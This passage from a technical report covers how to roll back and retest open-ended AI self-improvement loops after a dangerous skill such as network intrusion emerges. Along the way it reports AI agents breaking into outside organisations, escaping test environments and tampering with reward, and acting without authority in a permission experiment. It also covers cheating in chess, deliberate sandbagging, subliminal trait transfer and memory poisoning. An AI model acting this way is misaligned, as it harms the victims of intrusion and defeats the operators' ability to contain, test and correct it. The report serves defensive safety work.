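where $N$ is a set of random weights, $\beta$ scales the noise and $\alpha$, now a mixing fraction, sets the amount of damage. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the student keeps every old weight at half its size and adds noise at a twentieth of full strength. More damage costs more to repair but makes relearning slower. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, used 60–80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

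These models are small, and English and Korean are unusually easy to tell apart. Network intrusion shares most of its components with ordinary programming and system administration, so a forget set for it would overlap heavily with skills the operators want to keep. The student also learns only what the teacher does on the distillation data, so it may not acquire a useful skill that the loop discovered late if those data never require it.

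### Returning to a checkpoint

Returning to an earlier checkpoint has the same strengths and weaknesses as restoring a snapshot of an archive. In a single network, rolling back a lineage also means returning to an earlier checkpoint, because every update builds on the one before.

Choosing the checkpoint is harder than in an archive because a network can acquire a skill gradually. Suppose the hazard threshold is a 50% success rate on a set of intrusion tasks, and four successive checkpoints score 0%, 4%, 30% and 60%. The third is below the threshold, but a network restored to it may need only a little more training to cross it again. Even the first could be closer to the threshold than it appears, since the bilingual model in the Korean experiment also appeared to have no skill.

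If operators know which training data taught the skill, they can plan the training so that removing those data later is cheap. Bourtoule and colleagues introduced a way to do this in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). They called it SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Divide the data into separate shards and train one network on each, with no exchange between the networks.
2. Divide each shard into slices. Train on the first slice and save the weights, then add the second slice, train and save again, and so on.
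3. To answer a query, combine the outputs of all the networks, for example by majority vote.
4. To remove an item, go to the one network that saw it, restore the weights saved before its slice, and retrain from there without it.

Suppose there are 20 shards of 10 slices each, and training time is proportional to the amount of data. Stage $j$ of a shard trains on $j$ slices, so a shard takes $1+2+\dots+10=55$ units. If the bad item is in slice 8, the operators repeat stages 8, 9 and 10, which takes 27 units. Averaged over all $R$ slices, the share of a shard's training that they repeat is

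$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{R} j^2}{R\sum_{j=1}^{R} j}=\frac{2R+1}{3R}$$

or 70% when $R=10$. Since only one shard in 20 is affected, this is 3.5% of the full training cost. Most of the saving comes from the shards. Slices help more when the bad item is recent. If they are in date order and the item is in the last one, the operators repeat 10 units out of 55, or 0.9% of the full cost.

*Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) points out that the saving shrinks when deletions hit several shards at once. If a dangerous entry and its descendants total 20 items scattered at random, they will fall in about 13 of the 20 shards on average. Operators could avoid this by assigning each lineage to a single shard, but each network would then learn only from its own share of the lineages.

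*Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) classes SISA as exact unlearning, the same category as full retraining, because the affected networks never see the deleted data. According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), this guarantee covers only deletion requests that don't depend on the trained networks, but operators of a loop choose what to delete after seeing what the networks do. The same paper extends the guarantee to requests that do depend on the networks by selecting the shards independently of one another.

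When a loop trains on its own output, a bad item's influence can spread beyond its shard. Suppose one such item in shard 4 influences the combined system, which then writes new tasks that the loop distributes across all 20 shards. Retraining shard 4 without the item leaves those tasks in place. The operators would need either a record of what each task was derived from or a rule that keeps each network's output in its own shard.

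SISA can also reduce accuracy. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that SISA stays accurate on simple learning tasks but needs help, such as transfer learning, on complex ones. In transfer learning, every network starts from an already trained model, so if that model has the dangerous skill, every shard's network starts with it too.

### Retraining on filtered data

The network equivalent of a restart is to train a new model without the material that taught the skill. O'Brien and colleagues ran the largest open test of this, training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of text. They tried to keep the models from learning certain biology knowledge, a harmless stand-in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons.

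They built a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents. The stronger of their two main filters removed every training document with at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In the final phase, the weaker filter passed the flagged documents to a small language model, which restored those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

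The standard test of this knowledge, WMDP-Bio, is multiple choice and easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

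The experimenters then compared filtering with circuit breaking, applied to a model trained on unfiltered data.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | Knowledge largely absent | Knowledge largely suppressed |
| After training on unrelated text | No change | Knowledge quickly returns |
| After training on text about the topic | Resists up to 10,000 steps | Gives way much sooner |
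| Answer supplied in the prompt | Model uses it | Model usually can't use it |
| Training on the topic, with the answer also supplied | Model uses it | Model uses it |

The 10,000 steps covered about 300 million tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier safeguards. They also acknowledge that this isn't much training in absolute terms. It is about 0.05% of what the model had already received, and a loop that keeps training its network could exceed that amount.

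The fourth row is the most important for open-ended loops, because they constantly show the model stored material. If operators replaced the language model in the Darwin Gödel Machine with a filtered one but kept the old logs and agents, the new model could read about the dangerous skill there and use it. The experimenters tested this ability with 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with a particular abstract in view, and the filtered models did well on them. Operators who replace the model therefore still need to clean the archive. Combining filtering with circuit breaking covered more of the tests than either did alone, but no combination withstood the test in the last row.

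O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on particular facts. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. A loop that discovers a way to break into networks may combine common programming knowledge with a tendency to try whatever raises the score, so there might be little to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues measured relearning from text and didn't test whether a filtered model could find the missing knowledge by trial and error.

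### Subliminal learning

A filter can only remove what it detects, and networks sometimes pick up a trait from data that have no visible connection with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect and named it subliminal learning. They told a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model on the numbers alone, and it also came to prefer owls.

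A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows how this can happen. Let a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that gives the teacher its trait. The student takes one training step towards the teacher's outputs on some input. If $J$ describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights, the two models' outputs differ by about $J\Delta_T$. The student's weights then change by

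$$\Delta_S\approx\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T\approx\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The student never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves slightly towards it, whatever the input is about. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because its outputs then respond differently. It also doesn't indicate how much of the trait will transfer.

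A fondness for owls is a simple trait that a one-line prompt can produce. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complicated traits, including a new skill. In each case, the teacher and student came from the same base model, and the experimenters chose or filtered the training data to be unrelated to the trait.

| Trait | Training data | What the student copied | Student | Comparison | Teacher |
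|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 11,000 answers to general instructions | Text | 59.8% | 27.3% (untrained model) | 95.2% |
| Replying in French if the prompt has a female name | 90,000 number sequences | Probabilities | 23.5% | 0.0% (male names) | 95.5% |
| Cheating in a chess environment | 100,000 number sequences | Probabilities | 58.3% | 10.9% (untrained model) | Nearly 100% |
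| Predicting the outputs of a random network (share of variation explained) | 250,000 word lists and 10,000 answers | Probabilities | 0.38 | 0.27 (best straight-line fit) | 0.92 |

In the chess test, students cheated in at most 7.3% of games when the teachers they copied had no tendency to cheat, so training on numbers was not enough to cause that tendency.

In three of the rows, the student copied the teacher's full set of probabilities for the likeliest next tokens, which carries far more information than the text the teacher wrote. An archive normally stores only text. When the student copied text, it learned the answer format for the random-network skill but not the skill itself (0.00). The French habit still transferred, peaking at 17.0%, but needed 50 times as many number sequences. Letter counting transferred well through text, perhaps because the model could already do it a little.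 A checkpoint from just before a dangerous skill crossed the threshold can probably already do that skill a little too.

### How much the shared base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference for owls did not pass between different base models. Dubiński and colleagues found the same for letter counting. They trained a model from another family, Nemotron, on the Qwen teacher's answers. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control and 9.8% with no training.

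Later work has weakened this condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many pairs of small models on number sequences and counted how often the student preferred the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than every control did.

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
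| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these rates are well above chance, so transfer doesn't require a shared base model, but it is much stronger with one. The advantage was less consistent when students copied the teacher's probabilities, and the preference then passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. However, those probabilities included the ones for the animals' names, which weakens this result. When the experimenters removed the names, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. They tested only simple preferences,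 such as favourite animals, trees and colours.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 12.9% with no system prompt.

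But Tang and colleagues did observe transfer when they trained all the weights. So did Morgulis and Hewitt in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), where they gave the teacher its trait by directly altering its internal activity. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the conflicting results. LoRA limits how far the student can move from the base model, and transfer weakens as a higher rank loosens that limit. On this view, LoRA strengthens transfer but isn't necessary for it.

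Researchers also haven't settled why the numbers carry the trait. Blank and colleagues propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) that the student learns a single direction of internal activity that produces the trait, and that part of this direction is specific to each model, which would explain the weaker transfer between models. This proposal fits simple preferences better than skills. When Dubiński and colleagues optimised such a direction for the random-network task, it did as well as the student on familiar inputs (0.39 against 0.38) but much worse on inputs in between (0.11 against 0.29).

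### Entries written by a contaminated network

In all of these experiments, the student trained on the teacher's output. A loop that only shows stored entries to a frozen model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, is not known to be exposed to subliminal learning. A loop that trains on its own archive may be, and restoring a checkpoint can recreate the conditions in which the effect is strongest. If operators return a network to iteration 150, delete every entry that mentions intrusion, and resume training on the rest, the entries produced after iteration 160 will still come from a contaminated version of the same network. A filter or a hazard test could pass them all, because the trait would be spread across thousands of harmless-looking answers.

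The operators therefore have to sort the training data by which network wrote it, as well as by content. They can discard everything the contaminated network wrote, or keep its tasks and have the restored checkpoint answer them again. The letter-counting experiment suggests the second option would work. When Dubiński and colleagues had the original model answer the same 11,000 instructions, the student trained on those answers scored 26.6%, no better than before. However, the restored network may not solve the newest tasks, in which case the operators would lose those answers.

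They could also train a different base model on the old entries. Going by the results for number sequences, this would reduce the transfer but not reliably prevent it.

Testing the network that wrote the entries is a poor guide to how much of the skill the entries can pass on. Tang and colleagues compared teachers for the same student and found five cases in which a teacher from a different model passed on more of a preference than a teacher from the student's own base model, even though the first teacher's preference was weaker.

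## Testing whether a cleaned archive is clean

After a rollback, the operators have to decide whether the loop can safely resume. The remaining archive can be "clean" in three senses, and rerunning the tripwire on everything in it tests only the weakest.

### Three meanings of clean

| Claim | Evidence needed | Rollbacks that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| No entry shows the skill | A thorough hazard test of every entry | Pruning or lineage rollback, if the operators delete every entry with the skill; an earlier snapshot; a restart |
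| No entry derives from one that did | A complete record of descent, or a complete snapshot from before the skill appeared | Lineage rollback with complete records; an earlier snapshot; a restart |
| The loop is no more likely to reach the skill than a comparable loop that never had it | Repeated forward runs of both loops | A complete earlier snapshot or a complete restart, because each is itself a loop that never had the skill; pruning or lineage rollback only if forward runs confirm it |

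Rewinding the environment generator alone supports none of these claims, since the dangerous entry stays in the archive.

Evidence for the first claim has to come from the entries themselves. *MEMSECBENCH* tested whether agents could repair their own poisoned memory. After each repair, Chen and colleagues inspected the memory rather than accept an agent's report that it had finished, or a normal reply from the memory tool, as proof.

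A hazard test can't establish the second claim, because a descendant may have lost the skill and would then pass the test. The reliability of that claim depends on how accurate the record of descent is.

The third claim also covers carriers outside the entries, such as tasks, stored scores and logs. It can be false even when the first claim appears to hold. For example, Lee and colleagues' bilingual network seemed to have lost its Korean after unlearning but relearned it quickly. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in *MEMCUT* when they deleted only the direct statement of each secret. With the simplest memory system, the share of secrets the assistant revealed fell from 91–95% to 57–60%, but most of the secrets could still be worked out from the remaining messages.

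A loop can satisfy the third claim and still be dangerous, because the comparable loop may also be very likely to find the skill. Ferguson and Lalejini's Population A, for example, was very likely to find the perfect program well before it first did so. Operators therefore need to know the actual chance that the skill will return, as well as how that chance compares with a control's.

### Running the loop forward

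A forward run is a replay experiment that starts from the cleaned archive. The full test has six steps:

1. Decide in advance how many iterations each run will last (the horizon), how many runs there will be, what counts as a rediscovery, and what chance of return is acceptable.
2. Copy everything the resumed loop would read into a contained setting, including the archive, scores, tasks, generator state, prompts and logs. The setting has no connection to outside systems.
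3. Put the original dangerous agent, kept in quarantine until now, into a separate copy and check that the tripwire detects it.
4. Run several copies of the cleaned loop with different random seeds. Stop each one when the tripwire fires or the run reaches the horizon. Test every new entry, including low scorers that a staged test would barely examine.
5. Do the same with control loops that never had the skill.
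6. Compare how often the skill appeared in the two groups, then destroy the test copies.

Showing that an archive is clean takes much more work than showing that it is contaminated. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues point out that one successful attack proves a weakness, but a claim of recovery has to cover every relevant place where the unwanted influence could become active again. They recommend testing for the return of that influence after the agent resumes adapting.

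Testing a cleaned archive can recreate the dangerous skill. If the skill returns in 5 of 20 test runs, the operators have five new versions of it, and some may work better than the original. The logs of those runs are also dangerous, so the operators must keep them out of the loop they plan to resume. Agents can also escape containment during a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

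Strict containment can also distort the result. Agents without networks can't practise breaking into them, so a loop might look clean only because the test removed the opportunity. The operators have to supply simulated networks that reward the same behaviour as the original tasks.

### What a series of clean runs proves

Suppose the skill has a chance $q$ of returning within the horizon. Then $n$ independent runs will all stay clean with probability $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

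$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is the "rule of three", which medical researchers use when a treatment has not yet caused a particular complication. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the 1983 warning that seeing no events doesn't show there is no risk.

For 20 clean runs, the rule gives 15% and the exact formula gives 13.9%. The table shows how quickly the cost rises if each run costs about $22,000, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's (DGM's) 80 iterations on SWE-bench did.

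| Clean runs, with no rediscovery | 95% upper bound on the chance of return | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | $440,000 |
| 59 | 5.0% | $1.3 million |
| 100 | 3.0% | $2.2 million |
| 299 | 1.0% | $6.6 million |

A lower confidence level requires fewer runs. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the same formula to software that controls simulated robots, gives about 45 clean runs for a 5% bound at 90% confidence. It also suggests starting with a few runs and adding more only while the early results leave a realistic chance of meeting the target. A single rediscovery sharply increases the number of runs needed. If one of 20 runs rediscovers the skill, the bound at 95% confidence is 21.6%, and lowering it to 5% takes 93 runs in total with no further rediscovery.

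The operators can also mislead themselves by cleaning and testing repeatedly until the archive passes. If the skill has a 15% chance of returning in each run, the archive has a 3.9% chance of passing a 20-run test. If the operators clean it five times without effect and test it after each attempt, the chance of at least one pass is 18%. To allow for five rounds, they could require 99% confidence in each, which raises the number of clean runs needed for a 5% bound from 59 to 90.

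Statisticians have methods for checking the results after every run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a bound on the chance that the next input will cause a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Testers can update the bound as they go and stop once it falls below their limit. The method assumes that the inputs are independent draws from an unchanging source. Iterations of an open-ended loop don't meet that condition, because each one changes the archive that the next one uses. The operators should therefore count whole runs rather than iterations, and restart the count if they delete anything more from the archive.

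Even whole runs may not be independent. If a loop repeats itself exactly when given the same random seed, 100 runs from ten seeds provide only as much evidence as ten runs, and the bound is 26% instead of 3%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar complications in AI companies' published results. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic figure counted tasks that a model could attempt up to 30 times. Neither count can be used directly in a formula that assumes independent trials. A reported rate of 0% is even harder to interpret when the number of trials is not given.

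### Comparing with a loop that never had the skill

The formula bounds the chance that the skill returns but doesn't show whether contamination caused it to return. To test that, the operators need controls, like the agents Saleh and colleagues used that had never seen the deleted secret.

A good control archive has the same tasks, language model and selection rule as the cleaned archive, and has run for about as long. An early snapshot is cheap but may be a poor match, because its agents are less capable and may find the skill less often for that reason alone. The operators could instead run new loops from the first agent to the same age, at about $55,000 for each loop of 200 iterations, based on the DGM's average cost. They need several such loops, because 20 forward runs from one control archive show only how that archive behaves.

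Some new loops will discover the skill before they reach the right age. They must be left out, because a control must never have had the skill, but the remaining loops are probably the least likely to find it. Excluding them therefore makes the cleaned archive look worse by comparison, which is a safer error than making it look better.

Comparisons with few runs are inconclusive. For example, the skill might appear in 6 of 20 runs from the cleaned archive and 2 of 20 control runs. If both loops produced the skill at the same rate, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur about 12% of the time.

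The earlier example of a 200-entry archive shows how many runs a reliable comparison takes. When the language model could also write the skill unaided, the skill had a 40% chance of returning after pruning and an 18% chance after a restart. Detecting that difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 63 runs in each group. When the operators also removed the 30 one-step entries, the chance after pruning fell to 19%. Distinguishing that from the restart's 18% would take about 24,000 runs in each group.

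No practical test can show that the cleaned loop and the control have exactly the same chance of producing the skill. The operators have to choose a margin and show that the cleaned loop's chance exceeds the control's by no more than that. If the skill never appears in 20 runs of each loop, they can be 95% confident only that the cleaned loop's chance is at most 13.9 percentage points higher.

### Where the bound stops applying

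The bound applies only to the number of iterations tested. Twenty clean runs of 200 iterations each give a bound of 13.9% over 200 iterations. If the risk per iteration stayed constant, the bound over 1,000 iterations would be 53%.

The risk can also grow as new stepping stones accumulate. In the version of the 200-entry example without unaided writing, removing the 30 one-step entries left a 0.7% chance that the skill would return within 200 iterations and a 16% chance within 1,000. That archive would pass 20 test runs of 200 iterations each about 87% of the time. Operators who plan to run the loop for 1,000 iterations therefore need longer test runs, or must stop and retest before the loop exceeds the number of iterations tested.

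Changing the tasks also puts the loop outside the tested conditions. An environment generator will change the tasks as it adapts, so the operators should let it run during the test instead of fixing its tasks at the start. But they can't anticipate tasks that people add later.

Replacing the language model changes the variation operator, so clean runs with the old model provide little assurance about runs with the new one. In the permission experiment, the flaw was almost universal with one model and absent with another. A company that hosts a model may update it under the same name, so the people running the loop need to record the exact version and repeat the test after an update.

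### Skills the tripwire misses

So far the calculations have assumed that the tripwire always detects the skill. Let $s$ be the share of rediscoveries that it catches. The chance that a run both produces the skill and triggers the tripwire is then $sq$, so the bound on $q$ becomes

$$q_{\max}=\frac{1-0.05^{1/n}}{s}$$

If the tripwire catches half of all rediscoveries, 20 clean runs give a bound of 28% instead of 14%. If it catches one in ten, the formula gives a figure above 100%, so the runs provide no bound.

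The operators can estimate $s$ by planting agents known to have the skill. Copies of the original are too easy to catch, so they should include versions with different code, tools or triggers. If the tripwire catches 16 of 20, the best estimate of $s$ is 80%, but with so few agents $s$ could be as low as 60%, which would raise the bound after 20 clean runs to 23%. Even 23% is optimistic if the loop produces a version unlike any the operators planted.

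Whether a test draws out a skill also depends on what the tester gives the agent. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR in which changes in prompts, tools and other test conditions affected measured capability much more than changes of model version. It also cites Apollo Research, another evaluation group, as observing that models often succeed with tools at tasks they fail without them. In an open-ended loop, a later agent may gain the tool that the test left out. An archive that passed with basic tools could then turn out to have contained the skill all along.

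*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour found in a safety assessment as a lower bound on the worst that a model could do. Operators should therefore give agents more tools, time and attempts in the final test than the agents will have in the resumed loop.

Repeating the same test adds less than one might expect. Saleh and colleagues let their automated auditors ask up to ten questions to recover each deleted secret. Of the 3,088 successful recoveries, 3,081 came on the first question, seven on the second and none later. The auditors chose from only seven question templates, so a more inventive auditor might still gain from further questions.

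Operators should also use different tests for cleaning and for the final check. In the permission experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the updated test suite to choose among the programs stored in 48 archives. At iteration 100, all 48 chosen programs were safe on that suite, which by the formula above would put the failure rate below about 6%. But on tests with independently composed sequences of events, 6 of the 48 programs (12.5%) acted without authority. The 6% bound covered only failures that the first suite could detect, and the experimenters had chosen the programs for passing that suite.

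A rare skill may escape any test of realistic size. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) formalizes this limit. For a fixed scoring rule and a maximum number of trials, there is a rate of harm below which finding no harm is uninformative, however varied the prompts are. A stricter rule that also counts borderline cases may help, because the behavior it counts is more common. For example, operators could count every run in which an agent scans a network for weaknesses, as well as those in which it breaks in.

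Testing is harder when the agent recognises that it is being tested. If it then adopts a single strategy for all the tests, every result reflects that strategy, and adding more kinds of test reveals less than it otherwise would. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models trained to underperform deliberately, but its ten models and one team of auditors were too few to give a statistical guarantee of detecting them.

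### Scoring a clean-up

A clean-up can pass every hazard test by deleting everything, so a fair score has to count what it keeps. PurgeBench, a benchmark for poisoned agent memory, combines removal, usefulness and re-emergence in one number. It appears in Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, a proposal for a common format for agents' memory operations. The score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{2EU}{E+U}\times R$$

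where $E$ is the share of the poison removed, $U$ is the share of usefulness retained, and $R$ is resistance to re-emergence. The fraction is the harmonic mean of $E$ and $U$, which is low if either one is low. Doing nothing scores zero because $E$ is zero, and wiping the memory scores zero because $U$ is zero.

To apply this to an archive, let $R$ be the share of forward runs in which the skill does not return. Suppose the archive has 30 dangerous entries and 170 harmless ones. A cautious clean-up removes 24 of the dangerous entries and keeps 153 of the harmless ones, and the skill returns in 6 of 20 runs. Then $E=0.8$, $U=0.9$ and $R=0.7$, so the score is

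$$\frac{2\times0.8\times0.9}{0.8+0.9}\times0.7\approx0.59$$

A harsher clean-up removes all 30 dangerous entries but keeps only 85 harmless ones, and the skill returns in one run, for a score of 0.63. The two clean-ups score similarly, although the first leaves six dangerous entries in the archive. The formula gives equal weight to removing danger and keeping useful work, so operators facing a serious hazard should set minimums for $E$ and $R$ before comparing scores.

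Munirathinam tested seven procedures on a memory store with 30 poisoned entries of five types. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, scoring 0.64. Detectors for suspicious content scored 0.036, close to the score for doing nothing. They were designed to spot signs of injected commands and leaked secrets, whereas the poisoned entries were plausible but harmful statements.

Deleting by source removed four of the five types. The fifth was a malicious instruction hidden inside a useful memory from a trusted source, and no automatic procedure could remove it without destroying the useful part. If the five types were equally common, $E$ was 0.8 and the score could have reached 0.89. The actual score of 0.64 would then mean the procedure also lost useful memories or let some of the poison return.

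These figures come from a small test by the benchmark's own developer. The advantage of deleting by source may not carry over to an open-ended loop, because the loop writes nearly all its entries itself, leaving no untrusted outsider to filter by. The nearest equivalent is deleting by descent, which needs complete records. The fifth type resembles a useful agent with one dangerous tool, and the *memorywire* software quarantines entries of this type for a person to review.

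*Always-On Agents*, the survey of agents with persistent memory, proposes scoring separately whether a system carries out its duties, such as recording deletions and logging rollbacks, and whether it avoids violations, such as showing deleted content. A system that stores nothing would score perfectly on avoiding violations but fail on duties. Testers reconstruct the system's state from its answers to neutral questions and run their own checks on that state, rather than relying on the system's claim that it behaved correctly.

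Few published systems have a recovery process that could be scored. Of the 435 works in the survey, 27 offered any form of rollback. All 27 were from 2025 or later, and the share reached 9.5% among works from 2026. The survey found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

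## Choosing how far to roll back

Every rollback discards some work and leaves some chance that the skill will return. Operators can compare the options by putting both on one scale:

$$\text{expected cost}=L\,c+q\,H$$

Here $L$ is the number of entries lost, $c$ is the value of one entry, $q$ is the chance of rediscovery in the period the loop will run, and $H$ is the harm that a rediscovery would do. Moving from a narrow rollback (1) to a broader one (2) is worthwhile if

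$$H>\frac{L_2-L_1}{q_1-q_2}\,c$$

### Thresholds for the archive of 200 entries

In the earlier example, 5 entries had the skill, 30 more were one step away from it, and the loop ran for another 200 iterations. Pruning loses the 5, a lineage rollback that goes back far enough to remove the 30 as well loses 35, and a restart loses all 200. The chance that the skill would return was 26.4% after pruning, 0.7% after removing the 35, and zero after a restart if the new loop builds no stepping stones of its own.

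Lineage rollback therefore beats pruning when

$$H>\frac{35-5}{0.264-0.007}\,c\approx 117c$$

and a restart beats lineage rollback when

$$H>\frac{200-35}{0.007-0}\,c\approx 24{,}000c$$

If the variation operator also writes the skill unaided in 18.1% of runs, whatever the rollback deletes, the choice of rollback matters only in the other 81.9%. Every difference in $q$ therefore shrinks to 0.819 of its former size, and both thresholds rise by about 22%, to 143c and 29,000c.

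The DGM cost about $275 per iteration and stored roughly half of its agents, so each entry cost about $550. At that price, lineage rollback is better than pruning if a rediscovery would do more than about $64,000 of harm, and a restart is better than lineage rollback above about $13 million. A serious network intrusion could easily cost more than $64,000, so pruning alone is hard to justify for a skill dangerous enough to have a hazard threshold.

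The threshold for a restart is much less certain, because it depends on a very small probability. If the chance of return after lineage rollback were 1% instead of 0.7%, the threshold would be 16,500c. If the operators found only half of the 30 one-step entries, they would remove 20 entries and leave a 15% chance of return. A restart would then be worthwhile above 1,200c. A longer run also lowers the threshold, to about 1,000c over 1,000 iterations, because the chance of return after removing all 35 entries is then 16%.

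All of these figures make a restart look better than it is, because the loop built stepping stones the first time and could do so again. If as few as 0.7% of fresh runs found the skill within 200 iterations, a restart would be no safer than the lineage rollback and would lose 165 more entries, so it would not be justified however harmful the skill was.

Rewinding the environment generator discards tasks but keeps the entries, so it doesn't fit on the same scale as the other rollbacks. Operators can combine it with any of them. Rewinding the generator is worth adding if the fall in $q$, multiplied by $H$, exceeds the value of the harmless tasks lost.

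### Where the rule fails

The example assumed known probabilities, but operators of a real archive would have to estimate them. They would need 427 forward runs without a rediscovery to show, with 95% confidence, that the skill's chance of returning is below 0.7%. Even 20 runs of 200 iterations would cost about $1.1 million at the DGM's prices, ten times the cost of building a 200-entry archive from scratch. At these prices, it makes little sense to test an old archive just to avoid replacing it. The operators may still need the tests, because the skill could also emerge in a new archive.

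The rule also fails if nobody can bound the harm. The term $qH$ then outweighs any number of entries, so the rule always selects the option with the lowest $q$, however small its advantage. Applied consistently, it would also rule out the restarted loop unless that loop's chance of finding the skill were exactly zero.

Operators facing that kind of harm can set a maximum acceptable $q$ and choose the smallest rollback that stays below it, much as Sheth and colleagues define safety by a limit on estimated risk. With a limit of 1%, the lineage rollback is acceptable if the variation operator needs surviving entries to write the skill again. If it can write the skill unaided, no rollback brings $q$ below 18%, and the people running the loop have to change the variation operator or leave the loop switched off.

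$H$ also depends on how soon the tripwire catches a rediscovery. If the operators find a dangerous agent at once, inside a sealed loop, they have to do little more than roll back again. If the tripwire catches 80% of rediscoveries before they do any damage, the average harm is a fifth of the harm from an undetected rediscovery, and lineage rollback beats pruning only if that undetected harm exceeds about 585c.

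No rollback can undo harm that has already spread outside the loop, so that harm doesn't help the operators choose how far to roll back. It needs a separate response, such as warning the people affected. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Material left outside the archive can also help later agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a model that gained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left behind.

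### Four questions, in order

Operators can narrow the choice before they estimate any probabilities.

1. Which carriers hold the skill? If it is in a network's weights, deleting entries won't remove it, and the operators have to choose a checkpoint or train a new network. If it is only in entries, the weights can stay. Old logs and stored scores are cheap to replace, so operators should take them out of the loop's reach in any case and keep a copy for the investigation.
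2. Are the records of descent complete? If they are, the operators can remove a lineage and keep the rest. If not, they should restore a complete snapshot from before the skill appeared.
3. Do the tasks still reward the skill? If so, the operators need to replace or filter those tasks before resuming.
4. Can the variation operator write the skill unaided? If it can do so often, deleting more entries achieves little, and the operators should change the model or its instructions instead.

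The questions run roughly from the one that takes the least work to answer to the one that takes the most. Operators can inspect carriers and records directly, but they have to run agents on the tasks to find out which tasks reward the skill, and run fresh loops to find out what the variation operator does without the archive. They can sometimes skip ahead, because they may already be able to answer the last question from the old run's logs.

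Recent incidents support examining the training tasks before resuming. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems in 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that both companies named their reinforcement-learning environments as part of the cause. These are the tasks on which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI's investigation found that agents in one training run had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings.

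To test the effect of faulty tasks directly, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In simulations, the trained model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment shows what faulty tasks can teach a model, but it deliberately concentrated them, so it doesn't show how much harm a few would do in an ordinary training mix.

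### The case for the coarsest rollback

When operators are unsure whether any remaining entries carry the dangerous skill, they have good reason to delete more than the evidence requires. They can usually replace deleted entries with a predictable amount of work, but the harm from missing one that carries the skill may be permanent.

Restoring a full snapshot is also easier to justify than pruning the archive. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposes that they do so in a structured argument called a safety case. Operators who prune an entry from the archive would have to argue that they have also dealt with at least five other carriers of the skill, from the entry's relatives to the logs. If they are 90% sure of each of five independent claims, they can be only 59% sure of all five.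 Restoring a full snapshot requires two claims instead, that the snapshot is complete and that it predates the skill. Under the same assumptions, the operators can be 81% sure of both.

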